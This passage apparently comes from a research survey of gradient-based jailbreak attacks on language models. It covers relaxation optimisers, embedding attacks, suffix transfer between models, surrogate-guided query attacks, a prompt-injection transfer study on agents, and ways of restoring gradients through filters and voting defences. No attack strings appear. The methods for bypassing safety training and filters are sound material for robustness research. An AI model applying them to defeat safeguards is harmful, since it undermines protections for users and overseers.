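With 60 seconds of computing per request on Vicuna 7B, PGD succeeded on 87% of requests and GCG on 83%. PGD made about 1,700 steps in that time and GCG about 18, far short of its usual 500. The PGD times are averages over 25 requests run in parallel, which is reasonable because GCG filled the same processor with 256 candidates for a single request. The four-point lead means little, though, because Geisler and colleagues had tuned PGD on half of the test requests and their judge only checked for refusal words.

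They credit most of the improvement over GBDA to the choice of relaxation. Removing the Gini limit raised the loss only from 0.078 to 0.085, which is within the margin of error.

### From dense to sparse

Hu, Yu and colleagues, in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, a paper from the NeurIPS conference of 2024, found that the loss rose sharply when they rounded an unconstrained solution directly. The best mixtures spread their weight over many tokens, so the nearest single token was far away. Their method, ADC, starts with no restriction and tightens it as the attack succeeds. After each step, every position keeps only its $S$ largest weights, where

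$$S = \exp(\text{number of target tokens the model still predicts wrongly})$$

With eleven wrong tokens, $S$ is about 60,000, more than Llama-2's whole vocabulary, so no tokens are cut. With five it is 148, and with one it is 2.7, which the method achieves on average by keeping three tokens at some positions and two at others. Once every target token is right and the search no longer needs mixtures, $S$ is 1 and each position holds a single real token.

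The table gives success rates in percent on 520 AdvBench requests and on a harder test in which the model must produce one of 574 strings exactly. ADC ran from 16 starting points and used 93% of GCG's maximum compute. The combined method ran ADC from eight starting points, followed by 100 GCG steps if ADC failed, and used 67% of that maximum.

| Model and test | GCG | ADC | ADC, then GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
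| Llama-2 7B, requests | 53.8 | 96.2 | 96.5 |
| Vicuna 7B, requests | 99.4 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Zephyr 7B, requests | 98.1 | 99.8 | 98.8 |
| Llama-2 7B, exact strings | 41.3 | 32.6 | 75.4 |
| Vicuna 7B, exact strings | 90.6 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Zephyr 7B, exact strings | 52.4 | 92.9 | 98.4 |

All three models date from 2023. ADC was beaten only on exact strings from Llama-2. This fits an observation by Hu and colleagues that ADC slows down once the loss is low, because its steps are too large for fine adjustments. At that point, a few GCG steps do better.

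Tightening gradually with the adaptive schedule gave a 96.2% success rate on Llama-2, while keeping a constant one, two or three tokens per position gave 29.0%, 62.3% and 0.0% respectively.

### Later variants

*Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) replaced the projection with a multiplicative update. The update multiplies each weight by $\exp(-\eta\, \partial f/\partial w_j)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, then rescales the weights at each position to sum to 1. The weights can never become negative, so no projection is needed. Biswas and colleagues prove that the basic update converges for a smooth loss, but the proof doesn't cover the version they ran, and it applies to the mixtures, not the rounded tokens.

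The table below gives rates in percent from a test of four methods on 200 requests, with two language models as judges. The last column is for an attack that optimises the embeddings freely and rounds each one to the nearest token at the end.

| Model | GCG | PGD | Exponentiated gradient | Free embeddings, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 13.5 | 8.5 | 20.5 | 6.0 |
| Vicuna | 25.5 | 29.5 | 31.5 | 19.0 |
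| Mistral | 49.5 | 46.0 | 60.0 | 30.0 |
| Falcon | 47.5 | 25.0 | 50.5 | 19.5 |
| MPT | 43.0 | 24.5 | 45.5 | 20.5 |

Rounding only at the end gives the worst result on every model. PGD does worse than GCG on four of the five models, which conflicts with the 2024 result. Biswas and colleagues wrote their own version of PGD because Geisler and colleagues hadn't released their code. Either the reimplementation or the stricter judges could explain the difference.

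*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) returned to Gumbel-softmax but lowered the temperature during the run, typically from 2.0 to 0.1, so that the search begins with broad mixtures of tokens and ends close to single tokens. On Llama-2 this beat GCG, taking 2.5 minutes against GCG's 81, and finishing with GCG steps didn't help. GBDA's weakness on chat models may therefore not come from Gumbel-softmax itself.

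The speed is better established than the success rate. In their long runs, Cakar and colleagues produced one suffix per configuration and judged success by whether replies contained refusal words. In another experiment in the paper, a GCG suffix had a 76% success rate by that rule but 0% according to the HarmBench classifier. On Google's Gemma 3 models, their own attack's success rate fell from 58% with 1 billion parameters to 34% with 4 billion and 0% with 12 billion. They didn't run GCG on these models for comparison, so the decline could equally come from better safety training or from the relaxation.

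### Attacks that never return to text

An attacker who can feed vectors straight into a model doesn't need to round them to tokens. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) appended a few embeddings to each request and updated them by the sign of the gradient, as PGD does with pixels, but without limiting their size. On the open models of the time, the attack succeeded at some step of the optimisation on practically every request. With a single embedding, it succeeded on 99.4% of requests to Vicuna. This measure is generous because it counts a success at any step and judges it by keywords, but the contrast with token attacks on Llama-2 is still very large. The more recent embedding attack by Ciosek and colleagues on Qwen2.5-3B also succeeded more often than GCG on the same requests.

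Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, isolated the effect of tokens by minimising the same loss twice, once over 20 free vectors and once over 20 real tokens with GCG's search. The harmless goal was to get small models to answer English questions in German, and the loss was the distance between the model's internal activations and those that a known German-inducing vector would produce. At the lower of two strengths of that vector, Gemma-2-2B answered in German 97% of the time with the free vectors and 53% with real tokens. For Qwen3-1.7B, the rates were 93% and 80%. When Akar rounded the free vectors to their nearest tokens, none of the answers were in German.

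The difference on Qwen is only four answers out of 30 prompts. At the higher strength, the order on Qwen reversed, with 70% for free vectors and 97% for tokens, because the vectors drove the model so far from its normal state that it often produced nothing. An unconstrained search can find inputs that achieve a low loss without achieving the goal.

These experiments show that the gradient carries a usable signal about how to make a language model fail, since without one the free vectors would fail too. The experiments don't show that an equally effective text exists nearby, because free vectors can take values that no string of tokens produces. Part of the lost success is therefore due to poor search, and part may be because fewer effective attacks exist as text.

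An embedding attack exaggerates how vulnerable a model is if users can reach it only through text, but it is a realistic test of an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can insert vectors directly. Schwinn and colleagues found that it took less compute than removing the safety training by fine-tuning, and was at least as successful. It also gives a tester something close to an upper bound on what text prompts can elicit, because a text prompt is unlikely to bring out a behaviour that unrestricted vectors can't.

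The same reasoning makes these attacks useful for checking unlearning, in which developers train a model to forget particular information. Schwinn and colleagues attacked a version of Llama-2 trained to forget Harry Potter, using 55 questions about the books. They optimised the vectors to elicit opening phrases that didn't contain the answers, so that the attack couldn't supply them. The attack recovered significantly more of the supposedly deleted facts than direct questions did.

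### When the tokens change on the way back

Even a string of real tokens that works during optimisation may fail when it is submitted as text. The optimiser works on a list of tokens, but a user submits text, which the tokeniser may split differently. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the optimiser chose the tokens "jui" and "cy", which form "juicy" when written out. The tokeniser splits that word into "juic" and "y", so the model receives different embeddings from the ones the attack optimised.

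Guo and colleagues found that about 2% of tokens changed in this way, and that the texts usually still fooled the classifier. If each token in a 20-token suffix independently had a 2% chance of changing, about a third of suffixes would contain at least one change. The rate may well be higher for gibberish suffixes, since those experiments edited ordinary sentences and penalised odd phrasing. The remedy is to convert each candidate to text and back, discard it if the tokens differ, and measure success only on the tokens the tokeniser returns. A black-box search needs the same check if it works on lists of tokens, but not if it edits text directly.

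### How much discreteness costs

*Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents designed new attack algorithms, includes the broadest comparison of existing ones. It tested 33 methods with the same compute on five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each method had to find 15 tokens that make the model produce ten randomly chosen ones. Because the targets were random, methods could not benefit from tricks specific to refusals.

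GCG ended with a mean loss of 4.43, PGD with 4.44 and ADC with 4.47. GBDA and PEZ both ended at about 11. PEZ is a 2023 method that computes each gradient at the nearest real tokens and applies it to the continuous vectors. The losses appear to be averages per target token, in which case guessing evenly among 128,000 tokens would score 11.8. The two older methods therefore achieved almost nothing, even though they had the same access to gradients as the others.

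Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. ADC reached a loss of 0.27 on Gemma-2-2B, against 1.78 for GCG, but did much worse than GCG on Llama-2, at 6.63 against 4.15. Tuning ADC's settings on Qwen2.5-7B improved its results on that model but made them much worse on Llama-2, so an evaluator can't assume that settings tuned on one model will work on another. The best algorithms the agents designed had a mean loss of 1.85, against 2.51 for the best tuned version of an existing method. The agents built their leading design on ADC and added a mild form of Li and colleagues' gradient correction. The search over suffixes was unrestricted, so some of the winning suffixes might not map back to the same tokens when written out as text, but this doesn't affect the comparison of optimisers.

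The first premise of the case for black-box search is that gradients predict token changes poorly. This is true when one gradient is used for one long jump, but a relaxation combines many gradients over many short steps. Hu and colleagues' method depends heavily on combining gradients. It succeeded on 96.2% of requests to Llama-2 with momentum, which averages the gradients of roughly the last hundred steps, and on 4.0% without it. Discreteness makes gradients harder to use on text, but how much harder depends on the method, and the failure of the early relaxations is no longer good evidence against gradient attacks in general.

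## Why prompts optimised on one model often fail on another

Most commercial developers don't release their models' weights, so an attacker who uses gradients usually has to optimise a prompt on a surrogate model and hope it also works on the target.

### What the surrogate and the target have to share

The target receives the same text as the surrogate, but its tokeniser may cut that text differently. Suppose two tokenisers split two harmless words like this:

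| Word | Tokeniser A | Tokeniser B |
|---|---|---|
| sunflower | sun + flower | sunf + low + er |
| sunlight | sun + light | sunlight |

On a model with tokeniser A, replacing the token "flower" at position 2 with "light" turns "sunflower" into "sunlight", and the gradient has an entry for that replacement. Tokeniser B splits "sunflower" into three tokens, none of which is "flower", and encodes "sunlight" as one token. The same edit therefore replaces three tokens with one, and no entry in that model's gradient corresponds to it.

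An attacker also cannot average the gradients of two models with different tokenisers, because the gradient vectors have different lengths and their entries stand for different tokens. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* built single suffixes for several models by combining their gradients, which requires a shared tokeniser. A search that uses only scores avoids this problem. In *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) changed a suffix at random and scored each new version on several models, each with its own tokeniser. A gradient attacker could do something similar by using each model's gradients to shortlist edits in that model's vocabulary, then scoring the resulting texts on all the models.

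Models can have very different vocabularies. Nurlanov and colleagues found that Qwen's vocabulary contains 60% of Llama-2's 32,000 tokens, while Llama-2's contains only 11% of Qwen's 152,000.

Three other things must match at least roughly for an attack to transfer. The string must affect the target's internal representations much as it affected the surrogate's, and the target's safety training must have left a similar weakness. The chat format must also be similar, but each developer wraps the user's text in its own markers, and a commercial system may add hidden instructions, so the suffix runs in a different context from the one it was optimised in.

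A matching tokeniser is neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports tests of suffixes that make a model reason for longer. Suffixes built on Qwen lengthened DeepSeek-R1's output by 260 tokens, while those built on Llama had no such effect. The paper suggests that this is because R1 uses Qwen's tokeniser. But both sets of suffixes also lengthened the output of OpenAI's o3-mini, which can't share a tokeniser with both Qwen and Llama.

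The data from Nurlanov and colleagues also suggest that similar tokenisers don't ensure better transfer. The tokenisers of Llama-3 and GPT-3.5 split the optimised suffixes almost identically, yet suffixes from Llama-3 succeeded against GPT-3.5 on 51% of requests, compared with 68% for suffixes from Llama-2, whose tokeniser is less similar. They nevertheless call optimising across tokenisers the key driver of transfer, because suffixes built on a mixture of models did better, but the models in those mixtures also differed in training data and safety training. When Llama-3 replaced Llama-2 in a mixture of three models, success against GPT-4 rose from 12.2% to 22.0%, but success against GPT-3.5 fell from 82.9% to 61.0%. Every rate is a multiple of 1/41, which suggests a test of 41 requests, so the gain on GPT-4 was probably only four requests.

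### The claim of universal suffixes, and later tests

In 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* claimed that GCG could find suffixes that were both universal, meaning one suffix worked for many requests, and transferable, meaning it worked on models it was not optimised on. Most later work responds to this claim. The paper optimised two suffixes on a pair of Vicuna models and a third on two Vicuna and two Guanaco models, using 25 requests for each suffix. The table gives success rates in percent on 388 new requests to the commercial models of the time.

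| Target | No suffix | Better Vicuna suffix | Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 34.3 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0 | 31.7 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

The last column counts a request as a success if any of the three suffixes, or all three joined together, worked. The highest figures therefore describe an attacker with four tries, and no single suffix was close to universal. The paper suggested that the rate on GPT-3.5 was high because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies, making it in some sense a copy of the target.

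In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the optimisation and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. They measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful replies. To identify harmful replies, they used a classifier, Llama Guard, instead of searching for refusal words, a method that Tan and colleagues found to overstate success.

Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B, but the average increase in attack success was zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B. Developers had trained all three for safety on preferences between replies, not just on examples of good replies. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They gave commercial models less weight because their filters and system prompts were unknown and developers could have patched them against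 these suffixes.

In tests, optimised suffixes did not transfer reliably between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2. This is weak evidence about transfer, because suffixes optimised directly on the 13B version raised its rate of harmful replies by only 4 percentage points on average, so they had little effect to transfer.

A more recent paper, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026), avoids this problem by keeping only cases in which the attack had worked on the source model. It studies prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr used GCG on Qwen3-4B to optimise the text around the planted instruction, for either one task or many at once, then tested the results on seven other models. An attack succeeded if the agent carried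 out the planted instruction. Rates are in percent.

| Target | Optimised for one task | Optimised for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2 | below 2 |

The attacks kept roughly a third to three quarters of their success within the Qwen family and lost nearly all of it outside. Poor transfer only partly explains the low success rates on commercial models, because GPT-5 was hard to attack even directly. A black-box attack that queried it succeeded on fewer than 5% of attempts, while the transferred prompts succeeded on under 1% in the same comparison.

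### Competing explanations

One explanation is that the optimiser overfits, exploiting quirks of the surrogate that no other model has. In the 2023 experiments, success on commercial models rose during the first half of the optimisation and then began to fall, although the loss on the source models did not get worse. Nurlanov and colleagues found that suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on Llama-2, while suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better. The Qwen results also fit this explanation, since injections optimised for one task did better on the source model, but those optimised for many tasks did better on every larger Qwen model. Overfitting isn't specific to gradient-based attacks, since the suffixes that Nurlanov and colleagues tested came from a gradient-free search.

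Another explanation is that prompts transfer when two models represent inputs in similar ways. This idea comes from image research. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) estimated in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* that adversarial changes span a space of about 25 dimensions, and that two models share a significant part of this space, so a change in the shared part fools both.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested whether jailbreaks transfer better between similar models in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, using 20 open language models. To measure how similar two models are, they found the 100 prompts that each model represents most similarly to each of 10,000 harmless prompts, then calculated how much the two models' lists overlapped. They also ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts from an existing benchmark on every model. Transfer was never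 weak between very similar models, though it was also strong between some dissimilar ones.

They also deliberately made models' internal representations more similar. Training Qwen-2.5 14B on Gemma-2 27B's replies to harmless instructions raised the similarity between the two from 0.28 to 0.42, and GCG suffixes optimised on the retrained Qwen worked better on Gemma. Two other pairs of models gave the same result. This supports the 2023 paper's guess about Vicuna and ChatGPT, and it is stronger evidence than a correlation because it comes from an intervention. But training on another model's replies also copies its phrasing and habits, so the more similar representations may not fully explain the improvement.

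*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) found that GCG suffixes transferred better between more similar models within the same family (rank correlation +0.91), but not between models of different families (−0.34). Members of a family also tend to share training data, a tokeniser and a chat format, any of which could produce the correlation within families. The paper's defence trains a model to represent harmful prompts differently from another model, and it cut transfer to a Mistral model from 36% to 1.1%. However, the defence also trains the model towards refusal, and it weakened most attacks optimised directly on the defended model, so dissimilarity alone can't explain the drop.

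Two networks can apparently have similar representations and react alike to the same input while encoding it in different internal vectors. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that changes to an image's pixels often fooled other classifiers, while changes to a classifier's internal activations hardly transferred.

The remaining explanation is safety training. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on a small set of safety examples. Suffixes optimised on other models often worked on this fine-tuned model, but almost never on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta built from the same base with preference training. The two models share a tokeniser and most of their pre-trained knowledge, so the difference in training is the most likely cause.

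In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 GCG suffixes on each of four open models and tried each suffix on requests it was not optimised for. Their main measure was how far a suffix pushed the model's activations away from the "refusal direction", the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests. A stronger push predicted success on all four models. With the other measured factors at their averages, an increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama-3.2 and 37 on Llama-2. Similarity in meaning between the original and new requests was a very weak predictor of success.

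Ball and colleagues found that suffixes optimised on Llama-3.2 worked better on Qwen-2.5 than suffixes optimised on Qwen-2.5 did on Llama-3.2. Differences in safety training can explain this asymmetry, because a suffix strong enough to overcome the more resistant model may be more than strong enough for the less resistant one. Similarity between the models can't explain it, because it is the same in both directions.

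Safety training can't fully explain these failures, though, because harmless suffixes can also fail to transfer. Akar optimised one suffix per model to make it answer in German. The suffix optimised on Gemma-2-2B worked on 90% of the 20 training prompts on that model, but only 5% on Gemma-2-9B. Success fell from 95% to 60% when the Qwen3-1.7B suffix was used on Qwen3-4B, and stayed at 95% when the Llama-3.2-3B suffix was used on Llama-3.2-1B. Safety training doesn't teach models to refuse to answer in German, so the failure on Gemma-2-9B must have another cause.

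A cleaner experiment would be to give copies of one base model different safety training, then optimise a harmful suffix and a harmless one on each copy. If safety training is the main obstacle to transfer, only the harmless suffixes should transfer between copies. If the problem is overfitting, both kinds should transfer badly, and suffixes saved earlier in the optimisation should transfer better than the final ones. If representations matter most, both kinds should transfer best between the copies whose representations remain most alike.

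### Letting the target rank the surrogate's proposals

An attacker can use a surrogate's gradient only to produce GCG's shortlist of candidates, then test those candidates by querying the target, instead of optimising a finished prompt on the surrogate.

*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) tested a hybrid attack on the difficult task of making a model produce an exact string. Suffixes optimised entirely on Vicuna 13B never succeeded on Vicuna 7B. When the 13B model proposed candidates and the attack chose between them using the 7B model's own loss, the success rate was 38.8%. It was 79.1% when the 7B model also proposed the candidates, so the mismatch between the two models roughly halved the success rate.

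A surrogate that is useless for pure transfer can still help select prompts to try on the target. Hayase and colleagues attacked a version of GPT-3.5 using Mistral 7B without any safety training, so a prompt optimised on Mistral alone would have had no refusals to overcome. In each round, the attack scored 8,192 candidates on Mistral and sent the best 32 to the target. It produced 86% of the strings for at most 20 cents each, although the starting prompts alone produced 28%. Because the surrogate ranked candidates by exact loss, the result is stronger evidence for using surrogates than for using gradients.

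Whether the surrogate is worth its cost depends on how many of its proposals work on the target. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) analyses the case in which a surrogate writes whole prompts. If a share $\alpha$ of its proposals work on the target, the chance that at least one of $N$ independent proposals works is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^N$$

The same reasoning applies to single token replacements. Let $\beta$ be the share of random replacements that improve the prompt on the target, and $\alpha$ the share among the surrogate's proposals. Finding an improvement takes $1/\beta$ queries on average with random proposals and $1/\alpha$ with the surrogate. If a query costs $q$ and the surrogate's computation costs $c$ per proposal sent, the hybrid is cheaper when

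$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} > 1 + \frac{c}{q}$$

For example, suppose 1% of random replacements help, and $c$ equals $q$. If 4% of the surrogate's proposals help, the hybrid needs 25 queries instead of 100 and costs half as much in total. If only 1.5% help, it needs 67 queries but costs a third more than random search.

The hybrid therefore makes most sense when queries are expensive or limited and the surrogate resembles the target. In the tests within the Vicuna family, proposals from the 13B model worked nearly as well on the 33B model as on the 13B model itself, while those from the 7B model were much less useful on larger models. Even then, the advantage over pure search may be modest. Hayase and colleagues also built a version without a surrogate, which tried random replacements but concentrated them on the most promising position. They report that it needed only moderately more queries.

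A surrogate adds nothing if $\alpha$ is no higher than $\beta$, and it does harm if its shortlist leaves out the tokens that would work on the target. If half of the candidates are random, the search needs at most about twice as many queries as a purely random one. The surrogate is also unnecessary if the evaluator has the target's weights, or if queries are so cheap that random proposals are good enough. The hybrid needs a score from the target to rank the candidates, and OpenAI made this attack considerably more expensive by restricting access to token probabilities in 2023 and again in 2024. If a system returns only a refusal or a block, a surrogate can still suggest candidates, but there is no target score to rank them by.

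## Gradients through a chain of defence modules

An evaluator who has the weights of every module doesn't need a surrogate. The case for black-box search also assumes that gradients fail even with this access, because a chain of modules removes or distorts them.

### The gradient of a composition

Suppose a pipeline applies the modules $f_1, f_2, \dots, f_n$ in turn to an input $x$, and $L$ is the loss on the final output. By the chain rule,

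$$\nabla_x L = J_1^{\top} J_2^{\top} \cdots J_n^{\top}\, \nabla L$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient with respect to the final output. $J_i$ is the Jacobian of module $i$, a table of the rates at which each of its outputs changes with each of its inputs. Backpropagation starts from the loss and multiplies by one Jacobian after another until it reaches the input. If any Jacobian in the chain is zero, the whole product is zero.

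Products of many factors also tend to become very small or very large. If each module has one input and one output, each Jacobian is a single number. Twenty factors of 0.5 multiply to about 0.000001, and twenty factors of 2 to about a million. Researchers call these problems vanishing and exploding gradients.

A very small gradient can still be useful. PGD uses only the sign of each entry and GCG only the ranking of tokens, so dividing the whole gradient by a million changes neither. Problems arise when the numbers become too small for the computer to represent, when the attacker adds the gradient to a much larger one from another module, or when some directions shrink faster than others. If one direction is multiplied by 0.9 at each of twenty steps and another by 0.5, the first ends up more than 100,000 times as strong, and the gradient contains almost no information about the second.

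An exploding gradient is a worse guide for text. If the loss rises a million times as fast as the input but can vary by only a few units in total, that slope can hold only over a few millionths of a unit, and replacing a token moves the input much further than that.

Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, showed that such gradients can be mathematically correct and still useless for optimisation. One of their examples is a broad valley with a fine ripple on it:

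$$l(x) = 0.1\sin(xw/\pi) + (x/10)^2 + 0.1$$

The ripple is never more than 0.1 high, but its slope grows with its frequency $w$. At $w = 1000$ the ripple's slope reaches about 32, while the valley's slope at $x = 10$ is only 0.2, so the ripple dominates the gradient. A black-box estimate, computed from the loss at random nearby points, is much less affected because it depends on the ripple's height. Metz and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated walking robot, where the gradient's variance grew exponentially with the number of simulated steps. They add that black-box estimates get worse as the number of dimensions rises.

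This supports the second premise, but only for long or unstable chains. A pipeline of one model and two filters is short. The models themselves have dozens of layers, but their developers had to make sure that usable gradients reach the first layer, because backpropagation couldn't train the models otherwise.

### Filters that are very confident

A single module can also make a gradient vanish. Many filters compute a score $z$, called a logit, and use the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ to turn it into a probability that the text is unsafe. The slope of the sigmoid is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$. At a logit of 12, the probability is 0.999994 and the slope is about 0.000006. At a logit of 18, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability to exactly 1, so the computed slope is exactly zero.

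The evaluator can avoid this by differentiating the logit instead of the probability. The probability rises whenever the logit does, so both rank prompts in the same order, but the logit doesn't flatten out. This restores a useful gradient without weakening the filter. A successful prompt must still lower the logit from 12 to below the filter's threshold while achieving the attacker's goal, and such a prompt may not exist.

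### Modules with no useful gradient

Some modules have a derivative that is exactly zero or undefined, most often because they apply a hard threshold. In *GUARD-SLM* (2026), a classifier reads a small language model's internal activations and outputs 1 to refuse the prompt or 0 to let the model reply. A slight change in the activations almost never changes this output, so the derivative is zero everywhere except at the boundary, where it is undefined. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) describes a filter that measures how improbable an auxiliary language model finds each stretch of the prompt, and blocks the prompt if the highest value exceeds a limit. The decision to block has no slope either, but the value compared with the limit does.

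Retrieval has a similar effect. Many assistants look up documents before they answer. They compare an embedding of the query with embeddings of the documents and pass on the $k$ most similar. The similarity scores are smooth, but a slight change to the query's embedding usually leaves the same $k$ documents selected, so the text that reaches the main model doesn't change.

Discrete tokens are harder to work around when one model reads text that another has written. The first model's probabilities are smooth functions of the prompt's embeddings, but the tokens drawn from those probabilities are not. *AdvPrompter* (2024), which trains one language model to write adversarial suffixes for another, faces this problem because the suffixes are discrete. It also reports that gradients through token-by-token generation are unstable. For these reasons, it alternates between searching for good suffixes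 and training the first model to reproduce them, instead of training the two models as one system.

Other defences paraphrase the prompt before the main model sees it, or take a vote across several of the model's replies. *SmoothLLM* (2023) makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, runs the model on all of them, and returns a reply that agrees with the majority on whether an attack succeeded. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) lists six defences of this kind for language models.

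Nearly every current pipeline includes thresholds and generated text. Nasr and colleagues describe stand-alone detectors before or after the main model as a common defence, and any detector that screens replies has to read generated text. Retrieval is common in assistants that work with documents. Voting takes more compute, because every copy needs its own run of the model.

*SmoothLLM* states as a proposition that its defence "cannot be adaptively attacked by GCG" because it is non-differentiable, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the claim. Several developers of image defences had reasoned the same way.

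### How attackers restored gradients on images

Athalye and colleagues called the gradients of such defences obfuscated and named three types. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because of a non-differentiable operation or numerical instability. Stochastic gradients depend on the defence's random choices. Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when the chain is long.

For shattered gradients they used a stand-in, a method they named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

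1. Run the input forward through the real defence, including the non-differentiable module.
2. On the way back, replace that module's Jacobian with the Jacobian of a smooth function that behaves similarly.
3. Take a step and repeat, allowing more steps than usual because each gradient is slightly wrong.

Many defences clean up an image and return something close to the original, so the simplest stand-in is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth. A pixel at 0.47 becomes 0.5, and the true derivative of the rounding is zero. If the classifier's loss has a slope of 3 at 0.5, the stand-in passes that 3 back to the original pixel. After a few small steps the pixel passes 0.55, the defence rounds it to 0.6, and the classifier receives a changed image. The forward pass has to use the real module so that the attacker measures the slope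 at the image the classifier receives. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another.

For stochastic gradients, the attacker averages over the randomness. If $t$ is a random transformation, then under mild conditions

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla_x f(t(x))]$$

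so the mean of many sampled gradients approximates the gradient of the mean. This is Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Against a defence that randomly switches off neurons, ten samples per step were enough. The developers of a defence that randomly resizes and pads images had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Averaging reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

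Reparameterisation lets an attacker avoid differentiating through a long chain. Some defences run an optimisation loop $g$ that moves an image towards the nearest natural-looking one. The attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ produces only images that the loop leaves unchanged, so $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. The attacker can then leave the loop out of the calculation and follow the gradient with respect to $z$.

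The table shows how six defences from one 2018 conference fared. Accuracy is the share of images that the defended classifier still got right.

| Defence | Obstacle | Remedy that worked best | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Pixels become strings of ones and zeros | Stand-in | 0% |
| Compression, quilting and similar transformations | Non-differentiable, some also random | Stand-in and averaging | 0% |
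| Stochastic activation pruning | Random | Averaging | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random | Averaging | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Long chain | Stand-in | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Long chain | Stand-in | 55% |

Accuracy under a seventh defence, a detector of adversarial images, fell to 5% without any repair, because images made to fool the undefended classifier with high confidence already passed the detector. The attack on Defense-GAN only partly succeeded. Reparameterisation would have completely broken an ideal version, but the real loop altered even images that it should have left unchanged. The remaining two of the nine defences trained the classifier on adversarial images and didn't obfuscate gradients. Athalye and colleagues couldn't reduce the accuracy claimed for these two.

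### Why averaging can't repair a threshold

The formula for averaging requires a continuous function, and a vote isn't one. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem using a step function that is 0 below zero and 1 above it. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the input. The average output is the probability that the noisy input is above zero, which rises smoothly and has a slope of 0.4 at zero. But the step function is flat on both sides, so every sampled gradient is zero, and so is their average. The sampled gradients are also identical, which makes the wrong answer look reliable. Multiplying each output by its noise value and averaging the products gives the correct slope of 0.4 without using any gradients.

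Differentiating the outcome of a vote gives zero, however many copies the attacker samples. The attacker can instead average a smooth loss over the copies before the vote. This average is useful because the outcome depends on the attack's success rate per copy. With eleven independent copies, an attack with a 20% success rate per copy wins a majority about 1% of the time, and one with a 40% rate wins about 25% of the time.

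The proposition in *SmoothLLM* is thus correct in a narrow sense, since GCG can't differentiate the vote, but this doesn't rule out adapting a gradient-based attack to a voting defence. Text adds a complication that images lack, because changing a few characters can change how the text splits into tokens. The gradient entries for an altered copy then no longer correspond to the tokens of the original. This makes a gradient-based shortlist less accurate, though an attacker can still test each candidate on altered copies.

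Gradients can also be combined with score-only estimates. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) mixes the two and tests whether the gradients are trustworthy. If the loss varies a lot between nearby samples while the gradients hardly vary, the loss must contain jumps that the gradients miss, and the method uses scores alone. The test helped in controlled examples with known jumps. On standard robot-control tasks, giving more weight to whichever estimate varied less worked well without the test. Neither paper studied text, which has far more dimensions.

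### Diffusion purification, a long chain

Diffusion-based purification has been the hardest test of these remedies on images. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds noise to an incoming image, removes it over dozens of steps, and passes the result to a classifier. This process is meant to remove the adversarial change along with the noise.

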